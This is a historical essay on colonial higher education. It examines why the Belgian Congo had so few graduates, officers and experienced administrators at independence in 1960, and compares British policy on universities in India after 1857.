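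The Congo probably had between fifteen and thirty-odd graduates at independence, and the higher end is more likely if the count includes those who graduated that summer. Even 31 would be fewer than three per million people.

Several hundred more Congolese were still studying. Besides the 264 at Lovanium in 1959–60, Lacroix counted 76 at foreign universities in 1960. But Lovanium produced graduates slowly. Pidika Mukawa records that in 1964, students who objected to the expense of its tenth-anniversary celebrations put out a leaflet complaining that it had produced only 172 graduates in ten years. Even after four more years of teaching since independence, the total was far below what a country of that size needed.

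### Priests and seminarians

All these counts leave out Congolese who trained in Catholic seminaries. In *The Congo's Independence Struggle Viewed Fifty Years Later*, Weiss (2012), an American political scientist who was in the Congo in 1960, argues that this omission makes the figure of sixteen very misleading. According to Weiss, the Catholic Church promoted Congolese when no other colonial institution would. The first Congolese priest was ordained in 1917, and by 1960 about 3,000 Congolese had attended seminaries and more than 500 were active priests. Their demanding training included Latin and Greek. Weiss considers it "certainly superior to an average American B.A." in purely intellectual terms, and thinks that counting it would put the Congo quite high among African colonies.

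The usual figure of thirty graduates leaves out most of the highly educated Congolese because it doesn't count priests. The priests had completed years of study beyond secondary school, which is what higher education normally means. By that definition, the Congo had more than 500 people with higher education. When Lovanium opened, six of its seventeen Congolese degree students were priests.

The figure of 3,000 warrants more caution because it counts people who attended a seminary, some of whom may not have finished. The minor seminaries were secondary schools, so some of the 3,000 may have had no higher education. Weiss also gives no figures for other colonies, many of which had seminaries too, so his claim about the Congo's ranking is hard to test.

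The seminaries may also have been of limited use to a new government. The Church's leaders, who were mostly Belgian, forbade Congolese priests to take political or administrative posts. This kept more than 500 of the country's best-educated people, some among its most respected, out of the independence campaign and the new state. Weiss himself accepts that their training may not have prepared them well to run government services.

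Men who had left the seminary before ordination were free to enter politics, and several became leading figures, including Antoine Gizenga, Cléophas Kamitatu and the first president, Joseph Kasavubu. But the colonial administration had given such men only low-ranking jobs. Weiss considered this the biggest problem, because they had plenty of education but no practice in directing a bureaucracy.

### The missing professions

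Weiss writes that there were no Congolese medical doctors, lawyers or engineers at independence. Including seminarians in the count of graduates doesn't change this. Pierre Lebughe, who received his diploma in July 1959 as the country's first agricultural engineer, is an exception only if agronomists count as engineers. Lovanium's first civil engineers and first three doctors graduated in 1961, the year after independence, as did Étienne Tshisekedi, the first Congolese to earn a law degree there.

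The lack of lawyers was a fairly direct result of the minister's decision in 1953. Lovanium had no law students until 1958–59, when it enrolled five, and it had eight the next year. If the law faculty had opened with the rest of the university in 1954, it could have produced a few lawyers by independence.

The first doctors graduated almost seven years after Lovanium opened, so a medical student who started there in 1954 could not have qualified by June 1960. The medical assistants from Kisantu could qualify faster because they had already completed four years of study and two of practical work. Hiraux records that one of them, Jean Nkondi, went to France in 1960 under a United Nations programme and qualified as a doctor in three years. If Belgium had offered experienced assistants the same course in the mid-1950s, the Congo could have had its own doctors at independence.

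University degrees could not have produced experienced senior administrators by June 1960, because Lovanium had awarded its first only two years earlier. Although students and recent graduates would run the government for some months in 1960–61, they had had no time to work their way up through a ministry. Older clerks and former seminarians had years of service, but the administration had kept them in junior posts.

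## The Congo's independence and collapse, 1956–1965

In 1956 most Belgians who thought about Congolese independence expected it to be at least a generation away, but it came on 30 June 1960. Within two weeks the army had mutinied, Belgian officials had begun to flee and Katanga, the main mining province, had declared itself a separate state. The colony had no African army officers and hardly any Africans with experience of senior administration, and these gaps contributed to the collapse more directly than the lack of graduates, which people often blame.

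### The shrinking timetable

Belgian planners had expected to leave the Congo in 1985, but no government drew up a programme to meet that date. Brausch (1961), in *Belgian Administration in the Congo*, recalls that the governor-general accepted in 1952 that it was time to think about gradual political emancipation, but never used the word "independence" in a speech. Brausch was a colonial administrator who advised the ministry in Brussels from 1954 to 1957.

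The Belgian A. A. J. Van Bilsen did propose a timetable, in his article "Un plan de trente ans pour l'émancipation politique de l'Afrique belge" (a thirty-year plan for the political emancipation of Belgian Africa). Slade's *The Belgian Congo* (1960) repeats the article's story of a paternalist in Katanga who proudly displayed the schools, hospital and sports ground of a workers' camp and said, "See how well we look after our cattle."

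Congolese made their first serious public demands for independence in July and August 1956, in two manifestos, one from the Léopoldville periodical *Conscience Africaine* and the other from ABAKO, an association of the Bakongo people of the lower Congo. According to Brausch, people at the time were discussing a thirty-year plan that would have delayed full independence until 1986, and even this filled Belgians with "real terror". The minister and the governor-general dismissed the manifestos as nonsense and offered no plan of their own.

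In 1957 Belgium allowed men aged 25 and over in three cities to elect local councils, which then appointed mayors. The colony had no political parties, so associations representing a region or an ethnic group did best. In Léopoldville, ABAKO won eight of the ten mayoralties and 130 of the 170 council seats (Tödt, *Centrifugal forces of decolonization (1957–1960)*). Its leader, Joseph Kasavubu, used his first speech as a mayor to call for general elections and internal autonomy.

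Ghana was already independent when President de Gaulle, speaking in August 1958 in Brazzaville, across the river from Léopoldville, offered the French colonies a choice between independence and continued association with France. A group of évolués promptly petitioned the Belgian minister for "total independence". The government had set up a working group on the colony's political future, with no Congolese members. The group interviewed 212 Congolese and 250 Europeans, and its report of December 1958 contained no timetable and did not mention independence.

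Riots broke out in Léopoldville before parliament could discuss the report. On 4 January 1959 several thousand people turned up for an ABAKO meeting that the administration had banned, and football fans from a nearby match joined them. The rioting lasted three days, and estimates of the Congolese dead range from 250 to 400. Brausch blames unemployed young people, who he says destroyed schools that had turned them away for lack of space. If he is right, the limits on schooling had become a grievance even among people with far too little education to attend university.

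Nine days after the riots began, Belgium promised independence, and the proposed dates then moved forward very quickly.

| When | Who | Date of independence |
|---|---|---|
| End of the Second World War | Belgian colonial planners | 1985 |
| 1956 | Thirty-year plan | 1986 |
| January 1959 | Belgian government's five-year plan | about 1964 |
| June 1959 | Eight Congolese parties | 1961 |
| Soon afterwards | Patrice Lumumba's party, the Mouvement National Congolais (MNC) | June 1960 |
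| Early 1960 | Round Table in Brussels | 30 June 1960 |

Belgium gave way because it was losing control of part of the colony and did not want to fight for it. In the lower Congo, people refused to pay taxes and boycotted courts, markets and medical services. When the government held local elections there in December 1959, barely one voter in a hundred took part. France was fighting a long war in Algeria, and Weiss argues that neither the Belgian parliament nor the public would have accepted a similar one in the Congo. The government therefore called the Round Table for January 1960, expecting the Congolese delegates to quarrel among themselves. Instead, the delegates formed a common front, insisted on a date for independence, and got one only about four months away.

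Belgium only then began to train Congolese systematically for senior administration. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsontwerp betreffende de Vaste Uitvoerende Colleges in Congo* (1960), a bill dated 25 February, proposed executive colleges in which Congolese would share power with the governor-general and the provincial governors. It also required the governors to attach Congolese to the district commissioners and territorial administrators, the Belgians who ran the colony outside the capitals. These trainees would have had at most eighteen weeks to learn the job before independence.

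### The leaders' schooling and jobs

None of the four men who dominated Congolese politics over the next five years had a university degree.

Kasavubu, the former seminarian who became the first president, was the best educated. He had worked as a bookkeeper in the colonial government's finance department. Lumumba, the first prime minister, went to mission schools, took a short course for postal clerks and worked for years in the post office at Stanleyville, in the north-east. In 1957 he moved to Léopoldville and became sales manager of a brewery. Joseph-Désiré Mobutu also had a mission education. He served as a clerk in the Force Publique, then became a journalist on a Léopoldville daily and later Lumumba's personal secretary. Moïse Tshombe, the leader of Katanga, came from a family of traders and had attended Methodist mission schools. He was a businessman and sat on the governor-general's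 advisory council.

Of the 38 members of Lumumba's cabinet, Tödt counted 22 who had been clerks in the administration and six who had been journalists or doctors' assistants. University graduates were rare, although the foreign minister, Justin Bomboko, was one. Some ministers had gone straight from a junior office job to heading a department.

These men did have political skills, though, because they had spent years running alumni associations, study circles and newspapers, where they learned to speak in public, win followers and argue with officials. At the Round Table they got almost everything they asked for. A nationalist elite had formed despite Belgium's limits on schooling, but because Belgium also limited promotion, its members had never managed anything larger than an association or, in a few cases, a city district.

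Lumumba had once accepted the Belgian argument that education should come first. In a letter that Brausch says he wrote in jail in about 1957, he argued that the Congolese could consider the choice between autonomy and union with Belgium only when they had enough doctors, engineers, administrators and magistrates of their own. Belgium controlled how many Congolese could enter these professions, so this condition would have let it decide when the question came up. By the end of 1958, after attending a conference of African nationalists in Accra, Lumumba had dropped the condition and was calling for an immediate end to colonial rule.

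### An army without African officers

The Force Publique had African soldiers and European officers from its creation in 1885. No African rose above sergeant-major until October 1959, nine months before independence. Leloup, who found no earlier study of the reasons, offers three main explanations.

Each year village chiefs had to supply the army with a quota of men for seven years' service, and many used the quota to get rid of troublemakers. The towns, where most educated Congolese lived, were exempt until 1948.

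Most recruits could not read, and even the best-educated had only a primary certificate and some vocational training. In 1942 the army decided to take young men who had started secondary school, but the governor-general's council limited them to a tenth of each year's intake because the administration and private firms wanted them too.

The remaining explanation for the lack of African officers is what Belgians called "white prestige". They thought their rule depended on Africans seeing Europeans as superior, so a compulsory colonial school in Brussels taught white officers not to drink in front of their men or share huts with them. An African officer would have been a white officer's equal. General Émile Janssens, the last Belgian commander, wrote in 1961 that the white man's prestige reinforced the officer's, and that nobody could undermine one without damaging the other.

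There were so few candidates because of how Africans were recruited and schooled, but Belgian officials had written the recruitment rules and approved the school curriculum. Concern for white prestige would have kept out even a fully qualified African.

The colonial ministry's archives do not show whether the Belgians also feared that African officers would be disloyal. Leloup found no discussion of African officers there for 1908 to 1945, but some indirect evidence is consistent with such a fear. Congolese troops had staged three major mutinies between 1895 and 1900 and another in 1944, and Belgian officials were alarmed when Sudanese cadets mutinied in 1924. A governor-general's letter of January 1947 is more specific. Citing it, Leloup explains that the army had avoided recruiting in the towns because the authorities did not want men with military training going home to live near white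 settlers, whom they might attack.

That letter is good evidence that officials distrusted armed Africans, but little evidence that they distrusted educated ones. The clearest statement of the fear Leloup was looking for came in February 1958, when a member of parliament told Buisseret, the colonial minister, that a Congolese military elite would one day threaten the Belgian presence. By then the army had been training future officers for four years, and Leloup says such interventions were extremely rare.

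Pressure for change had begun with the soldiers. In 1943 Belgium sent Congolese troops to Egypt, where they saw white privates doing the same work as themselves and Africans from other empires in important posts. They asked for promotion to officer rank, the first recorded request of its kind. In November 1947 their commander, General Auguste-Edouard Gilliaert, proposed sending Congolese to the Royal Military School in Brussels and expected to have African officers within five to ten years.

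The people who blocked him were mainly civilians. The council that advised the governor-general included businessmen, settlers and clergy, and several objected to letting cadets see Belgium. A director of the mining company Union Minière thought life there would corrupt them. The president of a settlers' union said Africans were intellectually and morally unfit to be officers. The council approved only a secondary school for the army, and tight budgets and slow administration delayed its opening until 1954.

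The school, at Luluabourg, offered a preparatory year and six years of secondary education. Its first pupils would have reached Brussels in September 1961. Officials tried more than once to speed things up:

- In February 1957 the ministry's administrator-general passed on a proposal to fill the empty upper classes with pupils from civilian schools, who could have gone to Brussels several years earlier. Nothing came of it, largely because Janssens wanted to keep to the original plan.
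- Around the end of 1957 the governor-general proposed promoting veteran sergeants to adjutant, until then the lowest rank held by Europeans. Janssens refused for almost two years. He appointed the first nine on 1 October 1959, and 24 more followed in April 1960 under pressure from the minister.
- In February 1960, after the Round Table, the minister overruled Janssens and sent 22 candidates to Brussels early. Five came from Ruanda-Urundi, the neighbouring territory under Belgian trusteeship. They arrived in April, began the academic year in September and became officers three years later.

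On independence day, then, the Congo had 33 African adjutants and not one African officer.

### Mutiny, flight and secession

The Force Publique mutinied on 5 July 1960. Janssens had written on a blackboard, in front of some of his troops, "Before independence = after independence". He later said he had meant that the soldiers' duties remained the same. They took it to mean that Belgians would stay in charge, and they rose against their officers and the new Congolese government, which had left those officers in place.

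Soldiers and others attacked Europeans in several regions. Belgium sent in troops, and most of the European population left. Brausch writes that rumours had already spread in the last weeks of colonial rule that Africans would plunder white estates and massacre their owners, and that by the end of June any incident could have started a general panic. Virtually all the Belgian civil servants left too. Weiss writes that they left behind empty ministries and nobody with the knowledge to fill the posts.

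On 11 July Tshombe declared Katanga independent, with the support of mining companies, white settlers and some Belgian officials. But more than half of Katanga's voters had backed parties that strongly opposed secession, and his own party had formed the provincial government only because the Belgian parliament changed the rules just before the Congo's independence. Albert Kalonji, another rival of Lumumba, then proclaimed a separate state in Kasai, the diamond-mining region. Lumumba sent troops there, and the operation ended in a massacre.

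The United Nations sent peacekeepers at Lumumba's request, but they did not end the secession in Katanga. Lumumba turned increasingly to the Soviet Union for help, which led the United States, as well as Belgium, to see him as an enemy. On 5 September Kasavubu dismissed him. Lumumba refused to go, and on 14 September Mobutu, now the army's chief of staff, announced that he was suspending the politicians until the end of the year. He said that university graduates would run the country in the meantime.

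### The College of Commissioners

Mobutu created the College of Commissioners-General, which took office on 20 September 1960, after soldiers had occupied the government buildings. In *Deuxième rapport d'activité présenté au Secrétaire général par son Représentant spécial* (1960), Rajeshwar Dayal, who headed the UN mission in the Congo, records the appointment of fourteen commissioners-general and fourteen commissioners. The commissioners were supposed to act as technicians, keeping the ministries running and organising a conference where the politicians could settle their differences.

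Nearly all the commissioners were students or recent graduates. Bomboko became president of the College. Albert Ndele, who had studied at Leuven, took charge of finance, and Pierre Lebughe, the agricultural engineer of 1959, took charge of agriculture. Étienne Tshisekedi became commissioner for justice while still a law student.

Some of the future commissioners had met Belgian officials and businessmen that spring at a second conference in Brussels, on economic questions. The main nationalist leaders were busy campaigning and sent deputies, several of them young graduates. Weiss traces the commissioners' ties with Belgian interests to those meetings.

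The College did not stay neutral for long. Omasombo Tshonda's *Affaire Lumumba*, a study for the Belgian parliamentary inquiry into Lumumba's murder, draws on the minutes of 45 College meetings. At the first, André Mandi, who had been a junior minister under Lumumba, warned that if the commissioners evicted the dismissed ministers, people would think they were taking sides. He never fitted into the group. In December the commissioner Nestor Watum admitted that Mobutu had asked them to be neutral but that most of them had leaned towards Lumumba's opponents.

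In October army representatives brought a warrant for Lumumba's arrest to the UN's headquarters. Dayal refused to order the UN soldiers guarding Lumumba's house to help, because the warrant ignored the rules protecting members of parliament. Mobutu and the president of the College then publicly threatened to attack UN troops throughout the Congo. They did not carry out the threat, but several commissioners stopped cooperating with the UN for a time. On 11 October Kasavubu signed a decree that adjourned parliament and gave its legislative powers to the College. Dayal pointed out that the constitution gave the president only the powers it listed.

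The College made little progress with its two official tasks. Twenty-six army officers toured the provinces to choose delegates for the political conference but returned without any, and by the end of October the plan had failed. The College restored some order in the ministries, but Dayal reported in early November that foreign currency reserves had run out, nobody was collecting taxes systematically and there was no money to pay civil servants. Belgian advisers were returning to the ministries, partly through what looked like an organised recruitment campaign in Belgium.

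When the commissioners discussed resigning in December 1960, Jonas Mukamba objected that they had never been their own masters and that the decision belonged to Mobutu. Their mandate ran out at the end of that month, but they stayed on and were still in office when Lumumba's opponents murdered him in Katanga in January 1961. Kasavubu replaced them with a conventional cabinet on 9 February.

The College was the closest the Congo came to government by graduates, and its results did little to recommend the idea. But it was hardly a fair test, because the commissioners had almost no working experience, owed their posts to the army, and took over a state that had already broken down. Their record shows that a few dozen university-educated people could not repair the Congo in five months, but it is much weaker evidence of what several thousand could have done if they had been working in the ministries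 and courts since 1950.

The unrest continued for the next four years. Katanga's secession lasted until January 1963, and in 1964 a rebel movement with mass support took about half the country. Most of the prime ministers and ministers of these years were former clerks from the évolué generation. Tshombe himself led the government for a time. Mobutu seized power in November 1965.

### How much the missing graduates mattered

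The most direct explanation of the collapse begins with the army. Soldiers mutinied because they had no prospect of promotion, the Belgians fled because of the mutiny, and their flight emptied the ministries. Leloup calls the absence of African officers the major cause of the mutiny, an explanation that does not depend on the colony's limits on higher education.

The lack of Congolese officers was partly due to schooling, since more secondary schools would have produced more candidates. But the first 33 adjutants were veterans from the ranks, and Belgium could also have made its best sergeants officers without educating any graduates. France had let Africans become officers by seniority since 1899, although it kept them below the rank of major until the 1950s and had only 41 of them in 1932. Janssens opposed such promotions because he thought that every rank required its own diploma and that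 promotion under political pressure would lower the standard of training.

Leloup's stronger claim, that the problem would never have arisen if the army's secondary school had opened in 1947, is too optimistic. After seven years at the school and three in Brussels, the first cadets would have become officers in 1957. The most advanced class sent only ten pupils to Brussels in 1960, and at that rate the army would have had about thirty African officers at independence, none with more than three years' service. They could not have commanded the army, but they would have shown the soldiers that promotion was possible, which might have been enough to prevent the mutiny.

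The months after the mutiny suggest that promotions alone would not have made the army reliable. It had Congolese officers by September 1960, yet Dayal described its renewed indiscipline as the main reason public order was getting worse. A shortage of African officers also did not have to lead to mutiny within a week of independence, since Britain's West African colonies became independent with armies still largely under British command. However, Britain had commissioned its first African lieutenant there in 1942, and soldiers could see that the rank was open to them.

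Inexperience in the administration made the Belgians' departure disastrous, though it did not cause them to leave. If Congolese had been running even a third of the districts, some of the government would have kept working. This inexperience, too, had less to do with a lack of university education than with a failure to promote Congolese staff. The administration employed thousands of clerks, some with twenty years' service, as well as former seminarians, and could have trained them as district officers in the early 1950s.

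The lack of graduates therefore played a smaller role, at least in the events of July 1960. Tödt doubts that more graduates would have changed much while the Cold War was being fought on Congolese territory. They would have mattered more in slower and less visible ways. When the Belgian doctors and engineers left, the Congo could not replace them by promoting clerks, who lacked the training.

All these gaps came from the same general policy. Tödt sees the chaos as a direct result of Belgium's success in keeping Congolese out of politics, higher education and responsible posts. The argument is convincing for the policy as a whole. It also explains why the number of graduates became a popular measure of Belgian failure, since graduates are easy to count and their small number stands for everything else Belgium had withheld.

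Brausch disagreed. He accepted that Belgium had failed to train leaders, but he thought this too small a fault to outweigh its economic and social achievements. He blamed the collapse on a loss of authority. Missionaries and Catholic politicians had attacked the traditional chiefs, Belgian parties had brought their quarrels to Africa, and senior officials had hidden in their homes during the riots of 1959. Brausch had helped run the system, so he had reasons to look for the fault elsewhere. His account helps explain why the Europeans panicked and why so few Congolese were willing to obey orders from above, but not why there was nobody to take over when the Belgians left.

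Foreign intervention is the strongest rival explanation for what happened after the first few weeks. Katanga's population was divided, and the province would have struggled to secede without Belgian support. Losing Katanga's mines deprived the central government of revenue, and the attempt to recover them drew in the UN, the Soviet Union and the United States. Belgium and the CIA both worked to remove Lumumba. More graduates in Léopoldville would not have stopped any of this, but a disciplined army might have, because the mutiny gave Belgium its reason to send troops and left Lumumba without a reliable force of his own.

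### Would a longer transition have helped?

Weiss thinks the haste itself did great damage. In the four months between the Round Table in Brussels and independence, the Congolese leaders had to fight an election and had no time to Africanise the army or build a united movement. Their common front lasted only as long as the Round Table. In West Africa, the struggle for independence took many years, and in most colonies the nationalists had merged into one party before it ended.

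Weiss suspects that the Congolese would have been far better off if Belgium had kept control for a few more years. His view carries some weight because he shared the excitement when the independence date was announced, and says he would then have condemned even asking the question as support for imperialism.

There are good reasons to doubt him. It is unclear how Belgium could have kept control, because it had already lost much of the lower Congo and its own voters would not have supported a war. Congolese leaders were so suspicious of Belgian promises that in December 1959 they sent some colleagues abroad, ready to form a government in exile. Trying to impose a delay could well have started a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

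More time might not have produced unity either. The city elections of 1957 and 1958, meant as the first step in a gradual transition, set ethnic associations against one another in Léopoldville, Elisabethville and Luluabourg. Further rounds of local voting could have deepened those divisions. Katanga's settlers and mining companies would also have had longer to prepare for secession.

The most serious difficulty with a longer transition is that Belgium had already had time and used it poorly. In the thirteen years between Gilliaert's proposal and independence, the army produced no African officers. On its original schedule, the Luluabourg school would have supplied its first handful of lieutenants in 1964, the year the five-year plan would have ended. Weiss recognises this. His longer transition depends on rapid promotion in both the army and the administration, and he expects that Belgian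 and Cold War interference would have continued regardless. On those terms, he is probably right that a few more years would have helped. But most of the benefit would have come from the promotions, which Belgium could have started in 1950 without changing the date of independence.

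## India after 1857: restriction was debated, and universities grew

When India became independent in August 1947, Indians already held about half the posts in its senior civil service, and the universities of Calcutta, Bombay and Madras were ninety years old. Britain never tried to exclude Indians from higher education as thoroughly as Belgium excluded the Congolese, even after the rebellion of 1857. The legislative council passed the act founding Calcutta's university in January of that year, about four months before Indian soldiers mutinied at Meerut, near Delhi. It passed the acts for Bombay and Madras in July and September, while the British were still fighting to recover much of northern India.

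### The education despatch of 1854

The universities were part of a plan that London had sent out three years earlier, when the East India Company still governed British India under a government department called the Board of Control. Sir Charles Wood, the board's president, set out a system running from village schools to degrees in *The Despatch of 1854 on "General Education in India"*. The Company's directors signed the text as their own instructions to the governor-general.

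Wood took the University of London as his model. The new universities would examine students and award degrees, while separate colleges did nearly all the teaching. A college could affiliate and enter students for degrees if it taught the required courses and could vouch for the students' conduct. People of any religion could run an affiliated college, and Wood's list of suitable institutions included some that educated Indians had founded. The Company had turned down a university for Calcutta some years before, and Wood justified the change by pointing to the rapid spread of liberal education since then and the success of the medical colleges.

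He also wanted professorships in subjects that the colleges could not yet teach to an advanced level, and named law as the most important. He suggested that a law degree might become a qualification for pleaders and junior judges. Belgium, by contrast, left law out of Lovanium in 1953.

The rest of the plan depended on grants-in-aid. Wood believed the state could never pay for enough schools alone, so he offered money to any school that gave a good secular education, charged at least a small fee, had responsible local managers and accepted inspection. Each grant would be for a specific purpose, such as raising the head teacher's salary, and inspectors would ignore the school's religious teaching. Unlike Belgium's later grants in the Congo, these were open to every religion, so a Hindu landowner could apply on the same terms as a missionary.

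Wood hoped that private colleges would eventually allow the government to close many of its own or hand them to local bodies. He also told officials not to abandon a single school to probable decay. These instructions were hard to reconcile, and missionaries and officials were still arguing about them in the twentieth century.

Wood presented education as a moral duty, but he also said openly that it would bring Britain honest Indian officials, raw materials for its factories and an almost inexhaustible market for its goods.

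*Sir Charles Wood's Indian Policy, 1853-1866* (Moore, 1964) shows that Wood, like later Belgian and Dutch officials, worried about educating people whom the government could not employ. Bengal's colleges had concentrated on European literature and philosophy, and he complained that generous scholarships were adding to this class of "highly educated gentlemen". He wanted to keep the colleges open but have more of their students become engineers, surgeons and teachers, and he redirected the scholarships so that able children from the lowest schools could reach the highest.

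Moore also finds that Wood brought Indians into government service largely to delay the end of British rule, although Wood accepted that the end would come and that Britain should prepare Indians for it. In 1863 he told the governor of Madras that it was both the government's duty and in its interest to enlist as many Indians as it could. So Wood expected to prolong British rule by giving educated people a stake in it, whereas Belgian politicians of the 1920s thought educated people would threaten Belgian rule.

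In 1883, when he was over eighty, even Wood at first disliked a bill that would let Indian judges in country districts try cases involving Europeans. He wrote that Indians might start to ask why they should not rule themselves if they could rule Europeans. He changed his mind after talking to younger colleagues.

### Ellenborough and Granville

Critics of the plan used the rebellion to argue against it. On 19 February 1858 the Earl of Ellenborough, a Conservative and former governor-general, told the House of Lords that the spread of schools had affected the sepoys, the Company's Indian soldiers. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he read extracts from reports by a Mr Chapman, who was in charge of public education in Bihar, in the east. Chapman reported that people there believed missionaries were in the government's pay and the schools existed to convert them. He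 had been telling them that the government had ordered them to educate their children, which probably added to their suspicion. Ellenborough also read a letter from an army officer who considered the new education one of the chief causes of the outbreak. The officer wrote that every village school had Bibles, even if pupils were free not to read them.

Earl Granville, who replied for the government, saw no connection. Most of the sepoys came from Oudh, which Britain had annexed only in 1856 and which the new schools had not yet reached. He had also heard from Calcutta and Bombay that almost all Indians connected with the government's colleges and schools had stayed loyal.

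His point about Oudh is strong, although sepoys could have heard rumours about schools in other provinces. The loyalty of educated Indians is weaker evidence than he thought. They lived mostly in Calcutta, Bombay and Madras, cities that did not rebel, and many of them worked for the government or hoped to. They might have stayed loyal for those reasons regardless of what they had studied.

Granville accepted only one restriction, on teaching the science of war, and his reason was openly political. An officer who had been at the siege of Delhi told him that the rebels had matched or surpassed the British in the technical side of artillery and engineering, which the British had taught them. Granville thought this was no time to teach such skills to people whom Britain could not always trust.

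Granville then said that if India's 180 million people ever reached Britain's level of civilisation, Britain would have to give them a large share in their own government or be expelled. But while the fighting was still going on, he publicly rejected the idea that Britain had a duty "studiously to keep them in ignorance", even if ignorance made them easier to govern. The risk seemed distant to him, since in the same speech he called the English a superior race and doubted that Indians would ever catch up.

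Ellenborough could soon act on his view, because Derby's Conservatives took office within days of the debate and he became the minister responsible for India. On 28 April 1858 he wrote to the chairman and deputy chairman of the East India Company, advising them to withhold government money from schools connected with missionaries. He thought no other measure would do more to calm the population.

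A year later, in a debate also recorded in Hansard, the Duke of Argyll asked the Lords what had become of this advice. He argued that funding Hindu and Muslim schools but not Christian ones would not be neutral, and that in many places missionaries provided the only secular education. Ellenborough, by then out of office, answered that he had never objected to grants-in-aid as such. Derby, the prime minister, said that nobody had acted on the letter, which the chairman had never shown to the Company's other directors.

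Education did suffer from the cost of the rebellion. In June 1858 the directors ordered that no new spending, on schools or anything else, go ahead until the government in London had considered it. Lord Stanley, the first secretary of state for India, kept this rule in his education despatch of April 1859, in which he mainly asked officials in India how the 1854 plan was working.

Stanley's despatch confirmed most of Wood's plan, including the universities. According to Moore, though, Stanley was firmer than Wood on religious teaching and refused outright to allow Bible classes in government schools during school hours. He also doubted more than Wood did that grants-in-aid would ever produce enough village schools, because the poor could not raise their share of the money and richer Indians had little wish to raise it for them. Wood returned to office that June and kept the system anyway,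 but by 1864 he had to admit that it did nothing for people without means.

### Fear of religious offence

The people who wanted to limit schooling after the rebellion mainly feared religious unrest, and their proposals reflected this. Ellenborough's proposal would have cut off missionaries and left every secular college alone. Wood, too, worried about a "national religious movement" against British rule. When the archbishop of Canterbury and others pressed him in 1859 to allow Bible classes, he allowed them only outside school hours, for pupils who asked.

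Many Indians objected to the missionaries but still wanted the schooling. *The Christian Missions and the origins of the Indian Education Commission 1882-83* (Whitehead, 2004) describes a meeting in Madras in April 1859 at which six or seven thousand Hindus and Muslims gathered to defend their religions. They petitioned Stanley to end grants-in-aid and open more government schools instead. Their complaint about the grants had substance, since Derby told the Lords that mission schools in Madras received 28,000 rupees and all other schools only 5,600, although in another province the missions received far less than the other schools.

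Officials in 1859 feared another religious revolt, so opening more secular colleges was a fairly safe response. Their successors, who worried about nationalism, would have found this petition alarming, because secular colleges taught English and European political ideas just as well as mission colleges did.

*British Conservatism and the Indian Revolt* (2016) describes a slower reaction among Conservatives, who blamed the revolt on British exploitation and on attempts to westernise India. In later decades, they supported traditional leaders and customs over uniform Western administration and education. Educated Indians lost some official favour as a result but kept their colleges.

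### The Hunter Commission

Ellenborough's advice would have hurt missionaries most, yet twenty years later they demanded that the state withdraw from higher education. Whitehead traces the quarrel to Madras. In the early 1870s the government paid 30 to 40 percent of the costs of the Madras Christian College, the leading mission college there, but by the end of the decade it paid about 19 percent. In 1879 the missionaries complained that officials were depriving private colleges of funds while spending more on government colleges.

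They based their case on Wood's hope that the government would close or transfer its colleges. In twenty-five years, they said, it had transferred none and added fifteen. Fourteen religious societies formed a General Council on Education in India to press the point in London, with Wood himself, by then Lord Halifax, as its president.

The council also accused the government of neglecting the poor. By its figures, a quarter of government spending on education went to higher education and only a twelfth to elementary schools, and just nine in every thousand of the poor attended school. These figures came from campaigners, but information that the viceroy, Lord Ripon, gathered from the provinces appeared to support the charge. India had expanded higher education first, whereas the Congo later expanded elementary schools first. The difference was still visible after independence: India's 1951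 census found that about 18 percent of people could read and write, while the Congolese census of 1962 found 31 percent among those over 15.

Lord Hartington, the secretary of state, sided with the missionaries in 1881. He wanted the government to put elementary schools first and withdraw steadily from running colleges, while keeping a few as models. He wrote that India needed better artisans and farmers, not "classes who look down on the labour of their hands". The heads of the Congo missions made a very similar argument around 1919.

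Many officials in India disagreed. Colonel Macdonald, the director of public instruction in Madras, pointed out that his department directly managed only 131 of the 10,121 institutions it inspected. If the department closed a government school, he said, Hindu and Muslim parents would have to choose a mission school, pay for one of their own or leave their children uneducated. His counterpart in Bengal, Alfred Croft, thought the government could close Presidency College in Calcutta, but that physical science would probably suffer because private colleges could not afford to teach it. He also expected a fierce outcry throughout Bengal.

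Ripon knew that Indians were watching for any sign that the missionaries were giving the orders. In February 1882 he appointed an education commission, usually called the Hunter Commission after its chairman, William Hunter, to find out how officials had carried out the plan of 1854. Whitehead judges that the missions gained little from the commission and that many of its recommendations were ineffectual compromises. The central government refused to impose one system nationwide, so the provinces continued to differ widely. In 1880–81 private institutions had received about 70 percent of government education money in Bengal and Assam, but only 8 percent in Bombay.

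The dispute over state withdrawal from the colleges was about who should run them and who should pay for them. None of the campaigners in Whitehead's account proposed a limit on student numbers, let alone the entry quotas that Belgian officials set in 1948. Still, some Indians were bound to see withdrawal as an attempt to reduce the number of graduates. If Hartington had succeeded, richer families would have lost a subsidy, and many Hindus and Muslims would have lost a college they trusted.

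### Curzon's Universities Act

Lord Curzon, viceroy from 1899 to 1905, came closer to restriction with his Universities Act of 1904. By then, graduates had been leading the nationalist Indian National Congress for almost twenty years. Curzon's government presented the Act as a way to raise standards, and much did need fixing. Banglapedia's *Universities Act, 1904* explains that the government had been appointing fellows for life to each university's senate, and the senates had become unwieldy. The Act limited each senate to a hundred fellows with five-year terms.

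It also made affiliation harder. A college now had to satisfy the syndicate, the university's executive committee, on matters including its teachers' qualifications and terms of employment, its finances, and lodgings for students living away from home. The *Abstract of the Proceedings of the Council of the Governor General* (1905) records how Indian and British members argued over these conditions on 21 March 1904.

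The main critic was Gopal Krishna Gokhale, who had taught at Fergusson College, an Indian-run institution in Poona. He agreed that colleges should house their students, but pointed out that India was poor and that his own college had needed ten years of constant effort after affiliation to reach its present standard. He asked for a "reasonable time" to meet the new conditions. He also feared that a syndicate could demand that a sound college prove it would always have enough money. Thomas Raleigh, who had charge of the bill, replied that the wording already left room for good sense. The council rejected all five of Gokhale's amendments to the terms of affiliation.

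Supporters of the Act could point to real abuses. Alexander Pedler, the director of public instruction in Bengal, described colleges that dismissed their professors in April and rehired some of them at the end of June to save three months' salary. Asutosh Mukhopadhyaya, who later headed Calcutta University, told the council about a college in Bengal that had gained affiliation under a wealthy landowner. The landowner passed it to a speculator, who ruined it, and the syndicate found out only years later, when angry students complained.

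Some Indian members wanted stricter rules than the government did. The Sanskrit scholar R. G. Bhandarkar thought nobody should sit a university examination without attending a college, usually for four years. The government preferred to let the senate make exceptions, but Raleigh said it should not generally encourage private candidates. This rule narrowed access, since people who could not afford to attend a college were the most likely to study alone.

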